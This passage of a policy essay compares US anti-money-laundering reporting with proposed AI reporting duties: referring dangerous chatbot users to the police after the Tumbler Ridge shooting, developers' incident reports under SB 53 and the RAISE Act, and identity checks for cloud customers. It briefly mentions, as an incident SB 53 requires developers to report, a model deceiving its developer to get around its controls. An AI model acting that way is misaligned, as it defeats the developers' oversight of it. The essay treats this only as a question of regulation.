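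The main argument for the exemption is that reporting is a burden. Most of those tens of millions of companies presumably launder nothing, and a small business gains little from filling in another federal form. But the exemption leaves people who want to hide an obvious way around what remains of the register, which is to form an American company instead of registering a foreign one.

Banks also lose out, because they had hoped to use the register when checking customers, Sanneh (2026) reports in *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks*. They still have to ask companies who owns them, but now have less to check the answers against. In September, Sanneh (2026) reported in *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements* that FinCEN was planning to rewrite these duties as well.

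FinCEN published its proposal on November 17. The FDIC, a federal bank regulator, welcomed it as a way to give banks more flexibility to focus on the greatest threats (FDIC, 2026). Banks have until at least mid-January 2027 to comment. If the new rule relaxes banks' checks, the government and banks will both know less about company owners than Congress intended in 2020.

FATF and two regional bodies evaluated the United States, based on a visit in March 2026 (FATF, 2026). They concluded that the country was falling short on money laundering and terrorist financing, according to Appel's *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals* (2026). PYMNTS's *Global Watchdog FATF Presses US on Corporate Transparency Gaps* (2026) lists corporate transparency and the regulation of professionals outside finance among the vulnerabilities.

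According to *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026), an article on a personal website about offshore finance, the United States received the bottom grade, "Low", for ownership transparency and now faces closer monitoring by FATF. Pycraft adds that a separate request would let the government dispose of ownership reports that companies have already filed.

Fracassi and colleagues found that countries usually tighten their rules when FATF evaluates them, but the United States loosened its rules. FinCEN suspended most of the register a year before the assessors' visit and ended it for American companies five months after the visit. Pressure from FATF may work less well on such a powerful country.

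### Punishing only serious failures

The other recent changes concern how banks monitor and report. In October 2025 FinCEN and the bank regulators said in guidance that no rule requires a bank to review an account separately after each report to see whether the activity has continued, or to document a decision not to file. The point about documentation addresses the Bank Policy Institute's complaint, in its letter, that regulators expected a full, documented review even of cases that banks decided not to report. By the Institute's figures, only about 19% of alerts become cases, so banks spend much of their effort on activity they never report.

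In April 2026 FinCEN and three bank regulators proposed a broader change. Banks would direct more of their resources to higher-risk customers and activities. Regulators would judge programmes more by their results and concentrate on "significant or systemic" failures instead of "isolated, technical, or immaterial" ones. The Federal Reserve did not join the April proposal but published a matching one in July. In late October the law firm Morrison Foerster still described the April rule as a proposal.

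Takáts's model gives a reason this could help. In the earlier example, the bank reported everything once the expected fine for each omission, about $225, exceeded the $200 cost of a report. If regulators stopped punishing half of all isolated omissions, the expected fine would fall to about $112. The bank would then have no reason to report transactions that looked clean, and the police could again learn something from its reports. The proposal would not reduce the fine for a bank that barely monitors its customers.

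FinCEN has meanwhile kept punishing serious cases. In August 2026 it fined UBS Financial Services $125 million for wilful violations, its largest penalty against a securities broker. The firm had paid $14.5 million in an earlier case.

Under the change, regulators may overlook small failures until they become large ones. TD Bank's failure to monitor most of its transactions would count as systemic under any definition, but examiners would have to notice such a gap first. Stricter rules don't guarantee that they will, since TD's gap lasted more than six years under the existing ones. How much the change matters will depend on how examiners distinguish isolated failures from systemic ones, and a bank's lawyers will have good reason to argue that its failures are isolated.

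A harder problem is judging a programme by its results when hardly anyone records them. An examiner can count a bank's reports, or the requests that followed, but neither number measures how many crimes the bank helped to solve. A bank could raise its follow-up rate by reporting only easy cases of fraud and leaving out a complicated network of shell companies that might have mattered more. Without better data from law enforcement, examiners may go back to judging paperwork, or trust the bank's own account of its risks. The Justice Department's statistics therefore matter more to the 2026 proposals than they may seem to.

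Another change may help honest customers. In September 2026 the regulators said in a joint statement that banks may discuss suspicious activity with a customer as long as they don't reveal that a report exists. The bank can ask the café's owner where the cash came from, and explain that it is restricting or closing the account because of suspected fraud. The law already allowed such conversations, but a bank that feared breaking the secrecy rule had a reason to avoid them. If more banks ask, some owners will be able to clear up a misunderstanding before the bank files a report or closes the account.

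## Would reporting schemes for AI meet the same fate?

AI and cloud companies could face three kinds of duty that resemble those of banks. User reporting would require a company to tell the authorities about a customer whose use of its system suggests danger. Incident reporting would require a developer to tell them about its own safety failures. Customer identification would require cloud providers to check the identity of anyone who rents enough computing power to train an advanced model. User reporting is the closest to what banks do, and a mass shooting in Canada has made it politically urgent.

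### Should companies have to tell the police?

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people, six of them children, and then herself. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her ChatGPT conversations about gun violence. Van Dort's *Closing the Reporting Gap* reports that about a dozen employees reviewed them. Some wanted to alert the police, but the company's policy was to do so only if it saw an "imminent and credible risk" of serious physical harm, Newsday reported. OpenAI decided the conversations didn't meet that standard, banned the account, and contacted the police only after the shooting.

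The killer had meanwhile opened a second account. OpenAI told Canada's AI minister that it found this account only after the killer's name became public. The company has since lowered its threshold and says it would now refer the first account to the police (eWEEK, *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account*). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). In September, British Columbia sued the company in California for failing to warn the police (Tech Times UK, 2026, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*).

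Giansante, in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap*, argues for a legal duty to report by comparing AI companies with banks and health professionals, who can't set their own reporting thresholds. AI companies can, and no law penalises them for setting them badly. American law doesn't impose a duty either. Van Dort explains that it allows a company to disclose a customer's messages in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury, but never requires it to. Van Dort would make companies report serious threats to a tipline, where experts would decide whether to involve the police.

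Lior (2026), in *AI is already helping people plan mass shootings*, starts from a 1976 California ruling that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect an identifiable person when they have good reason to believe a patient seriously endangers that person. Lior proposes a narrow version of this duty for AI companies. It would apply only after software had flagged a user and people had reviewed the case, and at first only to the most serious and credible threats. But OpenAI's staff did review the Tumbler Ridge account and concluded that the threat wasn't credible enough, so a duty with a similar threshold might have changed nothing. Van Dort concedes that a law may not settle cases like this one.

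In *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, the law professor Robert Diab argues that AI companies lack the context to judge a threat. People ask chatbots for help with crime novels and violent games, or just vent. Professionals who assess threats look at a person's history and access to weapons as well as their words. In Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI had only the chats, while the police had made several mental-health calls to the killer's home and had seized guns there that were later returned to their lawful owner. Diab expects that companies with a legal duty to report would pass on ambiguous conversations to protect themselves, the same incentive banks have in Takáts's model.

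But what the police knew also supports the case for reporting. A bank's report is useful partly because investigators can combine it with information the bank doesn't have, such as whether the customer has a criminal record. Likewise, officers who knew about the guns might have read the chats differently from OpenAI's staff.

Diab's point about over-reporting is harder to answer for AI, because mistaken reports do more harm. A weak report about a planned shooting can bring armed officers to someone's door, while one about the café's deposits may sit unread in a database.

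### How many reports would be false alarms?

The answer depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common the targeted behavior is among the cases screened. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a billion people use a chatbot and one in a million, or 1,000 people, is planning serious violence. Software detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 900 dangerous users and about a million harmless ones, so roughly one flag in 1,100 would be correct.

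In the earlier bank example, the monitoring wrongly flagged 10% of innocent transactions, but one report in twelve still involved laundering. The bank did better because one in a hundred of its transactions was laundering. Half of the chatbot's flags would be right only if the software wrongly flagged no more than about one harmless user in 1.1 million.

Human review helps a lot. If reviewers dismissed 99% of the false flags and kept 90% of the true ones, the company would report 810 dangerous users and about 10,000 harmless ones, so about one report in thirteen would be right. That rate is similar to the bank's, but police would still look into about 10,000 people who had done nothing wrong.

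Actual referrals are far below this. OpenAI made "over 200" to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to a company post quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no breakdown of the number and no baseline to compare it with. OpenAI plans to publish regular reports from early 2027. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, referred two conversations to the police within six weeks and has published no threshold for referrals, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*. Companies that choose for themselves what to report aren't producing a flood of reports, so the flood is a prediction about what a legal duty would cause.

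Some commentators want an independent body to sort the reports before they reach the police. Diab compares this body to Canada's financial intelligence agency, the Financial Transactions and Reports Analysis Centre, which receives banks' reports and decides which information to pass on. He thinks it could reduce over-reporting and make decisions more accountable. But it would still depend on companies scanning millions of private conversations, and would see only fragments of a person's life.

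The workload might be manageable. If the body received all million flags in the illustration and spent 15 minutes on each, it would need about 140 full-time staff for a year. Each would have to pick out six dangerous users from about 7,000 harmless ones by reading their conversations. Access to police and health records would make this easier, but it would also mean opening the records of thousands of people because of something they typed.

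### What Canada's bill requires

The Government of Canada's summary, *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*, lists several duties for chatbot services under the bill the government introduced on June 10, 2026, but telling the police about dangerous users isn't one of them. Under the full text, published by the Parliament of Canada, a new regulator would instead issue guidelines on when a company "should notify" the Royal Canadian Mounted Police that someone may kill or seriously injure another person. Companies would have to disclose their criteria for notifying the police, "if any", and how many times they notified them.

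If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously hurt someone, the chatbot must immediately break off the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. The government could add further measures for such situations by regulation, and these might later include a duty to report.

The bill is close to what Geist recommended in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* after the shooting. Geist opposed a reporting duty and wanted companies to publish their thresholds and yearly totals. Geist (2026) recalls that when Canada considered mandatory reporting to the police in 2021, critics warned that it would encourage over-reporting.

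Opponents think the bill will cause over-reporting anyway. JCCF, a civil liberties group that campaigns against the bill, argues in *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* that unclear duties and large penalties will push companies to send false positives to the police. Sookman (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater. JCCF also says a chatbot can't interrupt dangerous conversations without monitoring all of them, which seems right even though another clause excuses companies from searching proactively for harmful content. But the guidelines on notifying the police are not themselves a duty, so a missed notification would not automatically bring a penalty. Lawsuits like British Columbia's may put more pressure on companies than the bill does.

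The bill is still in committee and could still change. The House of Commons heritage committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings from mid-November, according to Geist's *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026). MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reports that one day of public testimony remained by December 5, with amendments to follow in the new year. The government has a majority, so it can decide which amendments pass. Most of the argument has been about a ban on social media accounts for under-16s and the definition of hate speech.

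### Borrowing from the Bank Secrecy Act

Almost a year before the shooting, *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) proposed the Bank Secrecy Act as a model for catching people who use AI to make biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. A company that bans such a user can't stop them from moving to a competitor, but a central reporting system could warn the other companies.

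American law on child sexual abuse material shows one way to do this. Online services must report the material when they find it, but don't have to look for it. Courts have accepted this arrangement because the Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, not searches that a company chooses to make of its own service. But a company can avoid having anything to report by not looking. De Mello Barreto points to WhatsApp, where encryption prevents Meta from seeing the material, and notes that AI companies could similarly move to models that run on the user's own device. Lior raises the same worry about a duty to warn.

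Banks can't legally avoid reporting by choosing not to monitor, because the rules require them to monitor. The Supreme Court upheld the Bank Secrecy Act in 1974, partly because the Act covered specific kinds of transaction and gave the government no direct access to bank records without legal process. De Mello Barreto therefore suggests that AI companies might have to keep certain records too.

But chats are more intimate than bank records. In 2018, in *Carpenter v. United States*, the Supreme Court gave phone location data more protection than older rulings on bank records would have, partly because it reveals so much about a person. Courts that reasoned the same way about chatbots could strike down blanket monitoring. To reduce that risk, de Mello Barreto would limit automated scanning to a few predefined signs of catastrophic misuse, require data to be deleted after a set period, and stop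 the police from using it for lesser crimes. A similar issue arises in Canada, where the Department of Justice's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists protection against unreasonable search among the rights the bill may affect.

If American lawmakers require companies to report what they find but not to look for it, companies have an incentive to look less. A law that also requires them to look is more likely to be unconstitutional.

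### When companies report on themselves

AI incident reporting is more likely to produce too few reports than too many. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, so a regulator could read every report they filed. But a bank reports someone else's suspected crime, while an AI developer has to report its own failure.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours to report, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time.

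California's SB 53 defines incidents narrowly. A developer must report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) only if it leads to death or injury. If a model deceives the developer to get around its controls, the developer must report this only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer is the first to judge whether the risk is materially higher, and it has good reason to interpret "materially" strictly, whereas banks interpret "reason to suspect" broadly because they fear missing something.

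The fines may also be too small to matter. Suppose reporting an incident would delay a product and cost its developer $20 million in sales. A $1 million fine would not make reporting worthwhile even if the state were certain to discover the omission. Lawsuits and bad publicity could cost the developer far more than the fine, but only if someone discovered the cover-up.

Nobody outside government can yet tell how well this works. California exempts incident reports from public records requests, and the state's first anonymised summary is not due until 2027. Even then, a low number of reports could mean that models are safe or that companies are not reporting incidents.

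Other sources of information will therefore matter more than they do for banks. SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers, and the public first learned about OpenAI's handling of the Tumbler Ridge account from the *Wall Street Journal*. Illinois will be the first state to require yearly independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Audits should make concealment harder, though the independent tests that banks must arrange did not prevent TD Bank's long monitoring gap.

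### Identity checks for cloud customers

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim borrowed directly from banking in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). They proposed that American cloud companies verify customers who rent computing power above a threshold, keep records, and report high-risk customers to the government. Cloud companies can cut off rented computing power at any time, unlike chips that have already been sold.

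The US Commerce Department proposed a reporting scheme for AI in January 2024. Cloud providers would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind it in January 2025. In May 2025, the department warned cloud providers that they might need an export licence if they knew that a Chinese customer was training a model for weapons or military intelligence. A rule that depends on what providers know can again discourage them from checking what their customers are doing, although export law treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

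This scheme avoids much of the base-rate problem, because few customers need enough computing power to train an advanced model. Like currency transaction reports, it also uses a threshold, which requires less judgment than deciding what is suspicious. Inflation has made the fixed threshold for those reports catch too much. A fixed computing threshold would probably come to catch too little, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Egan and Heim wanted a threshold that the government could adjust.

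### Would the causes of the banks' trouble recur?

The table compares the schemes on five causes of trouble in anti-money-laundering reporting. The judgments are inferences from the banks' experience.

| Cause | Reporting users | Reporting own incidents | Checking cloud customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided penalties | Likely, as missed killers bring lawsuits | Reversed, as silence may be cheaper | Depends on the final rule |
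| No feedback | Likely unless police record outcomes | Avoidable with so few reports | Likely if security agencies keep results secret |
| No measure of success | Severe, as a prevented attack is hard to identify | Severe, as no reports may mean safety or silence | Less severe, as officials can check for known large training runs |
| Profit from the reported activity | Small, as one user brings in little | Large, as the developer sells the model | Large, as training runs are big orders |
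| Escape to unregulated channels | Easy with downloadable models | Possible for developers the laws don't cover | Possible through foreign clouds or privately owned chips |

Evading reports matters most for the users de Mello Barreto worries about. By the definition Sookman quotes, the Canadian bill covers publicly accessible chatbots that communicate over the internet, so a model that someone downloads and runs at home seems to fall outside it. An impulsive teenager may not bother to set one up. The Tumbler Ridge killer opened another ChatGPT account instead. Someone who spends months planning to make a biological weapon has more reason to make the effort, so user reporting may work worst against the most careful people. Cloud customers could also divide a training run among several providers to stay below the threshold, much as the café may have split up its cash.

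Several remedies already have advocates: mandatory human review (Lior), an expert tipline (Van Dort), published thresholds (Geist), limits on scanning (de Mello Barreto), and an adjustable threshold (Egan and Heim).

The banks' experience suggests other measures, such as making the police record what came of each referral from the start. The Canadian bill would count notifications but not record whether any of them helped, and American agencies have struggled for years to reconstruct that information for bank reports. With a few hundred referrals a quarter, collecting it would still take little work. Another measure is to punish companies for failing to run a serious review process, as American regulators now propose for banks, rather than for each dangerous user they miss. Copying the banks' full legal protection for mistaken reports would also be risky. American AI companies can currently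 disclose messages in an emergency only if they believe in good faith that the danger is real, which gives them some reason not to report everyone.

Penalties in incident-reporting schemes should work differently. A developer that reports an incident promptly could pay a reduced fine, or none, for the failure itself. If it hides the incident, the penalty should exceed what it gained by doing so.
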